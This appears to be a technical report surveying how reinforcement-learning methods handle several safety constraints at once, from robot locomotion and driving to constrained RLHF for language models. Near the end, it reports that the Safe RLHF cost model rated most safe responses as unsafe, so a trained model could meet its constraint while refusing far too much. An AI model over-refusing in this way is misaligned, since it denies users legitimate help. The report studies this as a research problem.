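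With two costs, the benefit of gradient shaping depends on the robot. Under PPO, one of the algorithms, the car was clearly over-cautious with equal weights, earning a reward of 137 and using only 61% of its tightest limit. With shaping, it earned 221 but exceeded that limit by 4%. The drone earned 367 with shaping and 230 with equal weights, and stayed within its limits in both cases. Shaping made little difference for the ball.

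The ball robot earned more reward with three costs than with two, even though an extra constraint cannot raise the best feasible reward. If the shared limits were the same in both tasks, the two-cost training must have stopped well short of the optimum. The cost for low speed may have helped by making the robot move.

Yao and colleagues used only PPO on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, where the robot has to reach a goal. With two costs, the car's reward was 30.6 under gradient shaping and 0.2 under equal weights. Random choice led to slightly more reward and slightly less violation than shaping. With three costs, the reward under shaping was only 2.2.

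Yao and colleagues added more costs to the ball task to test larger numbers of constraints. Gradient shaping performed consistently as the number grew, while the equal-weight and worst-violated methods struggled to learn safe policies. But the new costs had speed limits and boundaries similar to the existing ones. The filter removes such near-copies, so the test does not show how it handles many distinct constraints.

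Ni and colleagues did not include gradient shaping in their 2026 comparison. Their robots also learn from recorded data, while Yao and colleagues' robots learn by acting, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

### Combining the gradients

When two constraints conflict, gradient shaping acts on one and ignores the other until a later update. The joint repair step of Kim and colleagues, which they call gradient integration, uses all the gradients at once. Before any shortening to fit the trust region, it is the parameter change x that solves

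minimise ½ xᵀHx subject to a_i·x ≥ c_i for every i

For a violated constraint, c_i is the shortfall plus a small buffer, capped at the limit the trust region sets for that constraint alone. For a constraint with slack beyond the buffer, c_i is negative, so the step may use some of that slack.

The locomotion tests used three simulated robots, two four-legged and one two-legged. Each had to limit its body tilt, keep its centre of mass above a set height and match its footfalls to a schedule. A baseline with learned multipliers violated the constraints and earned the least reward. In a separate test of the repair rule, repairing the constraints jointly reached feasibility faster than handling them in order.

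Their theory does not establish the same benefit. For a simplified version of the algorithm, they bound the number of steps needed to reach feasibility with joint repair and with one-at-a-time repair. The two bounds differ only in a factor that depends on the gradients. They argue informally that joint repair makes this factor more favourable, but the argument assumes normally distributed advantages, and they concede that this assumption does not hold.

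The computation grows with the square of the number of constraints, but only while the policy needs repair. Ten constraints then need about 11 times as much work as three. For larger problems, Kim and colleagues suggest using a random subset of the constraints or updating the policy less often. Yao and colleagues object that the method requires trust-region training, whereas gradient shaping works with any Lagrangian algorithm.

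*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the simpler conflict between one task and one safety signal. Its method removes the conflicting parts of the two gradients and weights the results by the inverse of their lengths. With exact gradients and a fixed step size, every update in which the gradients conflict improves both task performance and safety.

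### Stable multipliers

Even with better gradient weights, one must still choose how fast to update the multipliers. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists sensitivity to the relative step sizes of the policy and multipliers, and oscillation near the constraint boundary, as weaknesses of the standard method. Many convergence proofs require the multipliers to update slowly, which allows more violations during training.

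With several constraints, the units of the costs also matter. If a change of units makes a cost's numbers c times larger, its violation and its gradient both grow by a factor of c. Its multiplier then rises c times as fast and is applied to a gradient c times as large. If one distance limit is in metres and an equivalent one is in centimetres, the second affects the policy update 10,000 times as strongly at the same learning rate. An engineer can correct this by giving each multiplier its own learning rate or by dividing each cost by its limit before training.

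Stooke and colleagues automatically rescale the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. With this correction, multiplying the rewards by 0.1 or 10 hardly changed training, whereas without it the results differed dramatically. They also divide the whole update by 1 + λ to keep a large multiplier from causing a huge step. The natural extension to m constraints is to scale each cost gradient separately and divide the update by 1 plus the sum of the multipliers. However, equal lengths do not remove overlap, because the shared direction of two parallel gradients still counts twice.

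Their main proposal changes how the multiplier responds to the cost. The ordinary update adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control. It reacts late and keeps pushing after the violation has ended. Stooke and colleagues add a proportional term for the current violation and a derivative term for a rising cost. Let J be the current cost, J′ the previous one and d the limit. The proportional-integral-derivative (PID) update is

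I ← [I + J − d]_+

λ = [K_P (J − d) + K_I I + K_D [J − J′]_+]_+

where K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of the three terms. Suppose the limit is 25, I starts at zero and the cost rises from 20 to 30. With K_I = 0.01 and the other two at zero, the multiplier becomes 0.05. With K_P = K_D = 0.1 as well, it becomes 1.55. If the cost then falls to 24, the PID multiplier drops straight to zero, while the ordinary one is still 0.04.

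In their simulated robot tasks, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept rewards relatively high over a wide range of K_I. The derivative term could prevent any overshoot of the cost limit. They tested only one cost but note that standard techniques extend the method to several. Tuning each of m constraints separately would mean choosing three strengths per constraint, or 3m in total. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalises the update further by estimating outside disturbances to the cost and compensating for them, though it has only simulated results.

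Another option is to normalise the multipliers. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set

λ_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(a_0) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_m))

and give the reward the remaining weight, λ_0 = 1 − λ_1 − … − λ_m. Training adjusts the numbers z_i, while a_0 is fixed. One constraint can still dominate, but the weights always add up to 1. To test this, they gave a video-game character an impossible constraint, never touching the ground, for 7.5 million steps and then replaced it with a feasible one. With ordinary multipliers the training diverged and performance collapsed, while with normalised ones it remained stable.

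Normalisation limits the reward's weight when there are many constraints. Roy and colleagues keep every z_i at or above zero, so if a_0 is zero, the reward's weight is at most 1/(m + 1). With five constraints, the limit is one sixth, even when the policy satisfies all of them.

In the same study, the character learned its navigation task under each of five constraints separately. With all five together, it met the constraints but failed the task entirely. Roy and colleagues fixed this by adding a sixth constraint, which required the character to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. In their best version, this constraint's multiplier replaces the reward's own weight whenever the multiplier is larger, so the character can make progress on the task before it has satisfied the other constraints.

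Fixed penalties did worse as the number of constraints grew. Roy and colleagues tried seven values for each penalty weight on a related task. With two constraints, two of the 49 combinations gave a policy that met the constraints and performed well, but none of the 343 combinations did with three constraints.

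## Ways to encode several safety requirements

So far, this report has treated each requirement as a separate threshold on an average. Designers also combine requirements into one number, rank them, impose them in every state, or end an episode when one is violated. These encodings lead to different policies, even though they can all sound the same in ordinary language, and the theorems cover only some of them.

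The table applies each encoding to the three-action problem. Action A gives a reward of 1 and no utility, B gives a reward of 0.5 and one unit of utility 1, and C gives a reward of 0.2 and one unit of utility 2.

| Encoding | Requirement | Best policy's reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed total | V_1 + V_2 ≥ 0.6 | 0.70 | Utility 2 is zero |
| Separate thresholds | V_1 ≥ 0.3 and V_2 ≥ 0.3 | 0.61 | Both hold |
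| Joint limit | Both utilities in the same step, at least 30% of the time | None | No policy qualifies |
| Strict priority | Smallest shortfall in 1, then in 2, then highest reward | 0.61 | Both hold |
| Every state | Both thresholds from every starting state | 0.61 | Both hold, since there is only one state |
| Ending on violation | A step without both utilities earns nothing | 0 | All policies tie |

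### One summed total

Under the summed constraint, B and C count equally, but B gives up less reward, so the best policy plays A 40% of the time and B 60%. This policy violates requirement 2 by the full 0.3.

Weighting the terms of the sum does not help much. With the constraint w_1 V_1 + w_2 V_2 ≥ 0.3 w_1 + 0.3 w_2, the best policy uses only A and B if w_2/w_1 is below 1.6, and only A and C if it is above. If w_2/w_1 is exactly 1.6, which is the ratio of the optimal multipliers, the correct policy ties with many others, as it does with fixed reward weights.

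Limiting the sum of nonnegative costs also limits each one, because no single cost can exceed the sum. Suppose two costs have limits of 5 and 20. Limiting their sum to 25 lets the first cost reach 25, five times its own limit. Limiting the sum to 5 keeps both costs within their limits, but it also rules out policies whose second cost is between 5 and 20, which the second limit would allow.

When several safety costs are added into one, every single-constraint theorem still applies, and bisection can still find the multiplier quickly. However, the guarantees limit only the total, not each cost. Under Safety Gymnasium's default summed cost, for example, a robot can make up for entering more hazards by hitting fewer vases.

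### Separate thresholds as rates

If each requirement has its own threshold, all the earlier results for m constraints still apply. The designer must choose m thresholds, and Roy and colleagues make this easier by using only costs that are 1 when an event occurs and 0 otherwise. Dividing the expected discounted total by the sum of the discount weights then gives the share of steps in which the event occurs. A limit of 0.01 means the event occurs in at most 1% of steps, and the designer can set it without a trial run to find typical cost values.

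Their video-game character was allowed to spend at most 10% of steps not looking at a marker, 40% off the ground, and 1% each standing in lava, speeding and running low on energy. In a larger game world, they dropped the speed limit and tightened the lava limit to 0.1%. The character learned to reach its goal within all four remaining limits, though this took up to 50 million steps.

Setting a separate limit for each requirement does not directly limit how often at least one is broken. The five limits in the first game add up to 53%, so a character could meet all of them and still break some requirement in more than half of all steps.

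In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking controllers for seven simulated robots under eleven constraints. (This is a different Kim from the author of the trust-region method.) The table gives the limits for Raibo, a four-legged robot, and the values its controller reached.

| Quantity | How the parts combine | Limit | Raibo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle out of range | Average over joints | 0.025 | 0.015 |
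| Joint speed out of range | Average over joints | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| Joint torque out of range | Average over joints | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Contact other than with the feet | Any contact | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| Body height or tilt out of range | Either one | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| Footfalls off schedule | Average over legs | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Unwanted body motion | Average of three speeds | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Foot slip | Average over contacts | 0.2 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
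| Foot clearance | Average over legs | At least 0.07 m | 0.11 m |
| Foot height | Highest foot | 0.11 m | 0.09 m |
| Left-right asymmetry | Sum over the action's components | 0.1 | 0.07 |

All seven robots, weighing 11 to 135 kg, met every limit. Moving to another robot meant changing one reward coefficient and adjusting some limits to the robot's size. In about 25 minutes of outdoor data from the real Raibo, the three joint costs were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002.

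The second column shows that separate constraints can themselves aggregate over joints or legs. Each robot has 12 driven joints, so an average of 0.025 allows some joint to be out of range in up to 30% of steps, and it could be the same joint every time. Likewise, one foot could drag along the ground if the other three cleared it by a little over 9 cm. Using a maximum over joints or legs, as the foot-height constraint already does, would rule this out.

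Kim and colleagues train with a log barrier but start from random policies that violate the constraints. Whenever the current policy exceeds a limit, they temporarily raise that limit to slightly above the policy's cost. The theorem that a log barrier keeps every training policy feasible therefore doesn't apply, though this matters less in a simulator. The amount by which they raise the limits needs some care, because at one large setting, training ended with unwanted body motion at 0.44, above its limit of 0.35.

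### Any violation counts

A joint probability limit restricts how often anything goes wrong. If E_i is the event that requirement i fails in a step, the limit is

P(E_1 or E_2 or … or E_m) ≤ δ

One way to encode several safety requirements is to combine them into a single ordinary constraint, with a cost of 1 whenever at least one requirement fails. The expected total cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so the single-constraint theorems apply without change.

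Taking the smaller utility before averaging can be much stricter than setting separate thresholds. In the three-action problem, a policy can provide each utility half the time, but no action provides both. The average of the smaller utility is therefore 0, while the smaller of the two averages is 0.5. Averaging first and then requiring the smallest slack to be nonnegative is equivalent to setting separate thresholds.

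If ten requirements each fail in at most 1% of steps, adding the probabilities shows that at least one fails in at most 10% of steps. When each fails in exactly 1% of steps, the true figure is 10% if no two ever fail together, about 9.6% if they fail independently, and 1% if all ten always fail at once. To guarantee 1% overall with separate limits, a designer would have to set each limit to 0.1%, which is ten times stricter than necessary if the failures always coincide.

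*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) reports separate and joint rates for three simulated robots that push a shared package past an obstacle. Under one standard method with multipliers, the robots reached the goal in 33.9% of episodes and avoided contact with the obstacle in 33.4%, but did both in only 7.0%. Given only the separate rates, the joint rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 33.4%.

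A limit per step also differs from a limit per episode. If 1% of steps contain a failure and episodes last 100 steps, every episode could contain one. For an episode limit, the designer can add a flag to the state to record whether a failure has happened, and assign an undiscounted cost of 1 only when the flag switches on. The expected total cost is then the probability of at least one failure, and the linear theory applies to the enlarged problem. The optimal policy may depend on the flag, so the agent has to observe it.

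### Separate limits and a product score in driving

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) compare several encodings on the same driving task. They fine-tune a three-billion-parameter vision-language model that writes its planned path as text. The NAVSIM-v2 benchmark scores each path on progress, comfort and similar qualities, then multiplies the result by zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or runs a red light.

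One version trains on this product score directly. Two others give fixed weights to the first three safety requirements and to the remaining qualities. The constrained versions maximise the remaining qualities and require a 99% success rate for each of the three safety requirements. They leave out the traffic-light requirement because the car almost always obeyed the lights anyway.

The results below are for 450 real test scenes. The last two columns are scores between 0 and 1.

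| Training | No at-fault collision | In drivable area | Right direction | Progress | Product score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Product score | 89.7% | 80.0% | 94.7% | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Equal fixed weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 90.0% | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Tuned fixed weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Three separate limits | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

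Training on the product score made that score worse, while training with separate limits raised it by 0.123. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), helps explain this. For each scene, the model proposes 16 paths, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If all 16 break some rule, they all score zero, and the scores don't show which path came closest or which rule each one broke. With separate costs, a path that stays on the road scores better on that requirement even if it collides.

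The tuned weights put 80% of the total on staying in the drivable area, but after training the car left it more often than before and made more progress. With separate limits, the car gave up some progress to follow the rules.

The product score is a reward with no limit attached, so this comparison doesn't quite test joint limits. A closer test would keep progress and comfort as the reward and require that at most, say, 3% of scenes have a failure of any kind, but none of the versions does this.

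The constrained car also missed all three 99% targets on the test scenes. Its failure rates were 4.3%, 7.2% and 1.1%, so it broke at least one rule in between 7.2% and 12.6% of scenes. In 5,462 harder synthetic scenes, many of which start from a bad position or heading, that range was 17% to 42%. The convergence theorems bound violations on the problem the agent trains on, so they don't cover a shift to new scenes.

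GRPO creates a further difficulty for multipliers, because it divides scores by their standard deviation within the group. If training first combines the reward and costs into one score S, component k ends up with a weight of

λ_k σ_k / σ_S

where σ_k is the standard deviation of that component and σ_S that of the combined score. If one of 16 paths collides, σ_k for collisions is 0.24. A reward that varies by only 0.05 would then count about a fifth as much as collisions at equal multipliers. Changing one multiplier also changes σ_S, and with it the weight of everything else.

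Girgis and colleagues instead standardise each component separately and then apply the multipliers. This raised the share of scenes in the drivable area from 88.7% to 92.8%. With the combined score, drivable-area compliance stayed below the target during training even though its multiplier approached the maximum of 1. Compliance improved within about 1,000 steps when the components were standardised separately. The collision multiplier rose sharply at around step 2,500, when collisions had become the weaker requirement.

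Separate standardisation divides by σ_k, which gives each violation more weight as violations become rarer. The update therefore no longer follows the gradient of the original Lagrangian, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. The zero-gap theorem still applies to the problem they pose, but the convergence guarantees for primal-dual methods don't cover this way of solving it.

With the same three limits, PPO, an older algorithm, did slightly worse on the real scenes (0.737) and slightly better on the synthetic ones (0.536, compared with 0.516). Separate limits therefore seem to matter more here than the choice between the two algorithms.

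### Strict priority

When requirements conflict, a designer may want to say which one gives way. A strict priority does this in stages. Write v_i(π) for the shortfall [b_i − V_i(π)]_+:

1. Find the smallest possible v_1.
2. Among the policies that attain it, find the smallest v_2, and continue through all m requirements.
3. Among the policies that remain, maximise the reward.

If the thresholds are compatible, all the shortfalls are zero and the order of the requirements makes no difference. The order matters in the three-action problem when both thresholds are 0.6. If requirement 1 comes first, the policy plays B 60% of the time and C 40%, for a reward of 0.38. If requirement 2 comes first, the shares are reversed and the reward is 0.32.

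The requirement with the larger penalty does not necessarily take priority. Suppose the penalty per unit of shortfall is 1 for requirement 1 and 1.2 for requirement 2. The best policy still meets requirement 1 and misses requirement 2, because moving probability from C to B also gains 0.3 in reward. Requirement 2 takes priority only if its penalty exceeds the first by more than 0.3.

Strict priority guarantees the first requirement whenever some policy can meet it, but it allows large shortfalls in the others to avoid a tiny one in the first.

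Each stage is a constrained problem with a zero duality gap if the states and actions are finite, but the multiplier bounds can fail. In the example, the last stage requires V_1 ≥ 0.6 and V_2 ≥ 0.4, and no policy exceeds both thresholds. An algorithm that relies on those bounds needs a small tolerance at each stage.

Girgis and colleagues mention a related idea in GDPO, another 2026 method, which can keep certain objectives switched off until prerequisite scores pass a minimum. This imitates a priority order during training but doesn't solve the stages one after another.

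### A constraint at every state

A policy can meet a safety threshold on average over starting states and still violate it from one of them. Suppose the agent starts in one of two rooms with equal probability. The first room is the three-action problem, and the second is the same except that B earns 0 instead of 0.5. With thresholds on the averages, the best policy plays B 60% of the time in the first room and never in the second. Its reward is 0.61, but it earns none of utility 1 in the second room. Requiring the policy to play B 30% of the time in each room lowers the reward to 0.535.

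*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* takes this further and demands safety at every step. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the safe region by h(x) ≤ 0 and define F(x) as the discounted number of violations after starting in state x. The constraint is

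F(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x

which holds only if no violation ever occurs. With several requirements h_1, …, h_m, a designer can replace h with their maximum and lose nothing, because the maximum is at most zero exactly when all of them are. The problem with merging averages disappears when every requirement has to hold all the time.

Statewise constraints give each state its own multiplier λ(x). A single multiplier would apply the same penalty everywhere, which tends to make the agent too cautious in safe places and not cautious enough near hazards. A continuous state space has infinitely many states, so a neural network has to represent λ as a function of x. The usual update adjusts the network's parameters in proportion to the violations, but this also changes the multipliers of nearby states, and the resulting errors make training oscillate.

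Zhang and colleagues change two things. The policy update weights the violation in state x by

max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

where ρ is a positive number, so a new violation has an effect before the network has changed. With λ(x) = 0.5, ρ = 2 and F(x) = 0.3, the weight rises at once from 0.5 to 1.1. They then train the network to output this new value, as in ordinary supervised learning. If violations remain too high, ρ grows by 1% at a time, up to a maximum of 5.

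They prove that the multipliers converge, in a weak sense, to an optimal function, and that every limit point of the policies is optimal. The proof assumes that the reward value is concave and F is convex in the policy. The usual way to get convexity is to switch to occupancy measures, but Zhang and colleagues write that this approach is hard to extend to infinitely many constraints.

The proof also needs an optimal multiplier function to exist, and its listed assumptions don't ensure this. F is never negative, so no policy can satisfy F(x) ≤ 0 with slack, and the Slater condition always fails. The earlier example with reward √x and utility −x satisfies the assumptions, with F = x, but it has no optimal multiplier, and the update above would raise λ forever.

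In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues relax the constraint to F(x) ≤ 0.1 to avoid overly cautious policies. This also makes slack possible again, but it allows, for example, a 10% chance of one immediate violation.

Across eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs each, Zhang and colleagues' method had the best overall balance of return and cost. Both a single multiplier and an earlier multiplier network oscillated strongly. When they restored only the usual network update in their method, the oscillations increased. The learned multipliers also made physical sense, rising in the area around an obstacle when the robot moved faster and needed more room to brake. The earlier network marked almost the whole area as dangerous.

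Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, use a state-dependent multiplier for highway driving. (They first presented the work at a conference in 2023.) A safety index φ rises as the gap to another vehicle shrinks or closes faster, and positive values mean danger. In a dangerous state, the index has to fall by at least a small amount η at every step, and in a safe state it has to stay at or below zero. The cost of moving from state s to s′ is

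max(φ(s′) − max(φ(s) − η, 0), −0.1)

With η = 0.1, a rise in the index from 2 to 2.2 gives a cost of 0.3. A fall from 2 to 1.5 would give −0.4, but the formula limits this to −0.1 so that the agent doesn't learn to be extremely cautious. Negative costs still weaken the constraint because the method adds up discounted costs over time. With little discounting, three steps at −0.1 cancel one failure at 0.3. A multiplier for every state therefore doesn't by itself enforce safety at every step.

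The learned policy proposes a path for the car, and a conventional planner then optimises around that path, subject to explicit collision constraints. The planner may relax these constraints at a penalty if it finds no other solution. In a highway simulation, the combination was safer and performed better than either part alone.

### Dividing a shared constraint among agents

When a team breaks a shared requirement, penalizing every member equally can teach them the wrong behavior. In the package-pushing task, one robot may need to steer the package around the obstacle while the other two keep pushing it towards the goal. If all three receive the same penalty, they may all stop pushing.

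Zheng and colleagues first turn the shared requirement into a single cost for the episode, equal to its largest violation. They assign each step the amount by which it raises the largest violation so far. If the package overlaps the obstacle by 0.1 m, then 0.3 m, then 0.2 m, the step costs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0, which sum to the episode cost of 0.3. When there are several shared conditions, they use the largest violation among them at each step.

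They then calculate how sensitive the episode's violation is to each robot's action at each step, by differentiating through a model of the physics. Let z_i be the size of this sensitivity for robot i, N the number of robots and Δc the increase in cost at that step. Robot i is charged

N Δc z_i / (z_1 + … + z_N)

For Δc = 0.2 and sensitivities of 3, 1 and 1, the robots' assigned costs are 0.36, 0.12 and 0.12. Their average is 0.2, so the split preserves the team's cost. All the robots use the same multiplier, which depends only on the undivided cost.

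With one obstacle, the team trained with the new method reached the goal without contact in 35.6% of episodes, compared with 7.0% for the standard multiplier method and 8.8% for training without a constraint. With three obstacles, every method did badly, and the new method succeeded in 3.5% of episodes. In a simulated traffic network, six agents controlled how many vehicles entered a shared centre. The new method kept 71.4% of the traffic flow achieved without constraints, while two constrained baselines kept 47.6% and 42.5% with similarly little congestion.

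A cost based on the deepest violation does not depend on how long the violation lasts. After one overlap of 0.3 m, the team can stay in contact up to that depth for the rest of the episode without increasing the cost. The sensitivities also measure only the size of a robot's influence, not its direction, so a robot that pushes the package away from the obstacle can receive as large a cost as one that pushes it towards the obstacle.

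Formally, this is one constraint, however many conditions and robots it covers. The duality theorem applies only if the policy observes the deepest violation so far and controls all the robots together. Here each robot instead acts on its own observations, which can create a duality gap. Each robot also learns only from its own share of the cost and ignores how its actions affect the others' shares. The convergence theorems for the shared Lagrangian therefore don't cover this update.

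### Ending the episode on violation

Another common approach is to stop rewarding the agent once it breaks a rule. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, use a softer version in which a violation ends the flow of reward with some probability. For violation c_i of requirement i, this probability is

δ = the maximum over i of p_i × min(c_i / c_i^max, 1)

where c_i^max follows the largest recent violation and p_i is the highest probability the designer allows for that requirement. The simulation itself continues. The agent just learns as if all present and future rewards were multiplied by 1 − δ.

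With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, an uninterrupted run has a discounted return of 100. Violating a constraint at every step with δ = 0.05 reduces this to 16. A single violation removes 5% of the remaining reward, so the agent will still violate a constraint when it gains more than that by doing so. Because the penalty depends on the remaining reward, rewards must be nonnegative, or the agent could benefit from ending early. Adding a constant to every reward increases the penalty for violations, although it would leave the best policy unchanged in a constrained problem that never terminates.

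With fixed probabilities, this encoding is ordinary reinforcement learning, so it needs no multipliers, joint margin or duality theorem, but it doesn't guarantee how often violations occur. Chane-Sane and colleagues state their problem with a probability limit for each constraint, but their algorithm doesn't use those limits, and the designer has to adjust p_i instead. The encoding also works better for avoiding events than for reaching required averages. In the three-action problem, every action lacks at least one utility. If each action's shortfall counts as an equal violation, all three actions carry the same penalty and the agent still prefers A.

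Their robot, a small four-legged machine called Solo-12, had more than 60 constraint terms. They covered these quantities:

- Safety: torque (3 Nm), joint speed (16 rad/s), joint acceleration (800 rad/s²), rate of change of the commands (80 rad/s), foot contact force (50 N), and no contact with the knees or body.
- Style, on flat ground only: body tilt (0.1 rad), hip angle (0.2 rad), time each foot spends in the air (0.25 s), two feet on the ground while walking, and a default pose when standing still.

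For collisions and contact forces, p_i was 1. For the other constraints, p_i rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot could explore before complying with them.

On flat ground in simulation, this controller broke the torque limit on at least one joint 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a penalty method that also earned less reward. When any violation was certain to end the reward, the robot learned nothing. As Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest, it probably broke some constraint at every step early in training and so received no reward to learn from. Breaking at least one constraint at every step is much more likely with 60 constraint terms than with one.

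They then tested the real robot on stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body, with 160 attempts per version. The standard version succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A second version, which treated following the commanded speed as a constraint instead of a reward, succeeded in 90.6% of attempts but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time. Keeping the style constraints active on all terrain reduced success to 34.4% and raised torque violations to 3.7%, because a robot cannot climb a platform while keeping its body level.

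## Several constraints in language-model training

When a language model answers a question, it in effect takes a single action. The prompt x is the state, and the whole response y is the action that ends the episode. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a separate network, the reward model r(x, y), learns to score the preferred response higher. Constrained versions add models that learn from other judgements, such as which response is less harmful, and the scores from these models are the utilities g_1, …, g_m.

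Training also penalises the distance from a reference model π_ref, usually the same language model before reinforcement learning. This keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the learned scores are reliable. The problem becomes:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × the average over prompts of KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[g_i(x, y)] ≥ b_i for every i

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and β sets its weight. The model's answers do not affect which prompts arrive next, so the assumption that every policy visits every state is no longer needed.

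### The best policy for fixed multipliers

For fixed multipliers, let s = r + λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_m g_m be the combined score, and define

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(s(x, y)/β) / Z_λ(x)

where Z_λ(x) is the average of exp(s/β) over the reference model's responses to x. Taking logarithms gives s = β log(π_λ/π_ref) + β log Z_λ. If we substitute this for s in the regularised objective, π_ref cancels, and any policy π scores

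β log Z_λ(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_λ)

on prompt x. The divergence is zero if π = π_λ and positive otherwise, so π_λ is the only optimal policy. The dual function follows at once:

D(λ) = β × the average over prompts of log Z_λ(x) − λ_1 b_1 − … − λ_m b_m

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, derive this formula for m constraints. As before, the slopes of D are the slacks of the constraints. The matrix of second derivatives is the average covariance of the safety scores under π_λ, divided by β. If every score lies between 0 and 1, the curvature in any direction is at most m/(4β). The dual is therefore smooth in all m multipliers, with the same factor of m as under entropy regularisation. (Huang and colleagues print the smoothness constant as G/β, where G limits the length of the score vector. It should be G²/β.)

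The three-action problem can represent one prompt with three possible responses. Suppose the reference model gives A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%, and β is 0.1. The constraints still force probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, but the optimal multipliers are about 0.70 and 1.22. With a reference model that gives all three responses equally often, they are about 0.47 and 0.77. The rarer a required response is under the reference model, the larger its multiplier has to be.

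### Safe RLHF: many harms, one cost

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2023, has a single constraint. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the loss used to train Safe RLHF's cost model. One part of the loss uses comparisons of which response is more harmful, and the other uses safe or unsafe labels to push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Safe RLHF then trains the language model with PPO and one multiplier to maximise helpfulness while keeping the average cost under a limit.

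The related PKU-SafeRLHF dataset (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) contains 265,000 question-answer pairs, with labels for 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, all of which a single cost model combines into one number.

Merging the harms into one cost makes the optimisation easy. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, do not need to retrain the language model. They sample responses to a small set of prompts, find the multiplier λ by binary search, and use r − λc to choose among several candidate responses. This search, like bisection in general, relies on there being only one multiplier.

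The merged cost gives safe responses negative scores, so nine responses at −1 can offset one at +9. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) also criticises how the cost model learns. Five responses to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, and the comparisons can push a harmless response's score above zero just because the others were safer.

Pandit and colleagues tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model. It rated 94 as safe, and human experts agreed on 86 of them. A classifier that Pandit and colleagues trained on plain safe and unsafe labels rated 786 as safe, and the experts agreed on 714. The cost model therefore recognised at most 12% of the safe responses. In one case, a novelist's character needed to pick a lock, and the cost model rated as unsafe a response that advised having the character call a locksmith.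 A policy can satisfy a constraint on such a score and still refuse far too much, and convergence theorems do not rule this out.

### Separate thresholds and one-shot training

Other researchers gave each requirement its own threshold. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues studied rewards made up of several component models, each of which stops tracking real quality once the policy pushes its score too high. They set a threshold for each component and used multipliers to adjust the weights. In 2024, a group at Meta proposed constrained generative policy optimisation, which uses different reward models and judges for different types of task. The judges check individual responses for specific failures.

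Huang and colleagues require the trained model to beat the reference model by a set margin on each of m safety scores. Their method has two stages:

1. Sample responses from the reference model, score them with all the reward and safety models, and minimise the dual function on the stored scores.
2. Train the language model once, using the combined reward with the resulting multipliers.

A designer who changes a margin or β can reuse the stored scores. In a one-constraint example, Huang and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and 128 responses from Alpaca-7b-reproduced, a seven-billion-parameter model. Gradient descent on the multiplier converged at a geometric rate.

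With several constraints, the speed of the search for multipliers depends on how strongly the safety scores are correlated. Huang and colleagues prove that the multipliers are unique if no weighted combination of the scores depends on the prompt alone. Scores that nearly duplicate each other come close to failing this condition and slow the search. If two scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the dual function has 19 times as much curvature in one direction as in another, and gradient descent needs roughly 19 times as many steps as with uncorrelated scores. With ten such scores, the ratio is 91. The extra steps take little compute when each one only reweights stored scores, but they would take a great deal if each one required training a new language model.

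The stored samples can miss a required response that the reference model rarely gives. If the model gives it 1% of the time, 128 samples have a 28% chance of missing it, and the estimated dual function then treats the response as impossible for that prompt.

The multipliers from the first stage are also correct only for the ideal policy π_λ, which the trained network may not match. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore alternate between updating the multipliers and retraining the model in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (2025). They prove that the result is optimal up to an error that depends on how well the network can represent the ideal policy, and test the method on PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. The repeated training again adds computation and brings back the difficulty with overlapping constraints.

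### Predicting the next step

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, February 2026) proves a guarantee for the final policy with any number of constraints, using a method that doesn't fully solve the policy problem for each set of multipliers. Each iteration first takes a trial step for the policy and the multipliers, using the previous iteration's predictions. It then returns to the starting point and takes the real step, using the values from the trial. This damps the tendency of the policy and the multipliers to oscillate.

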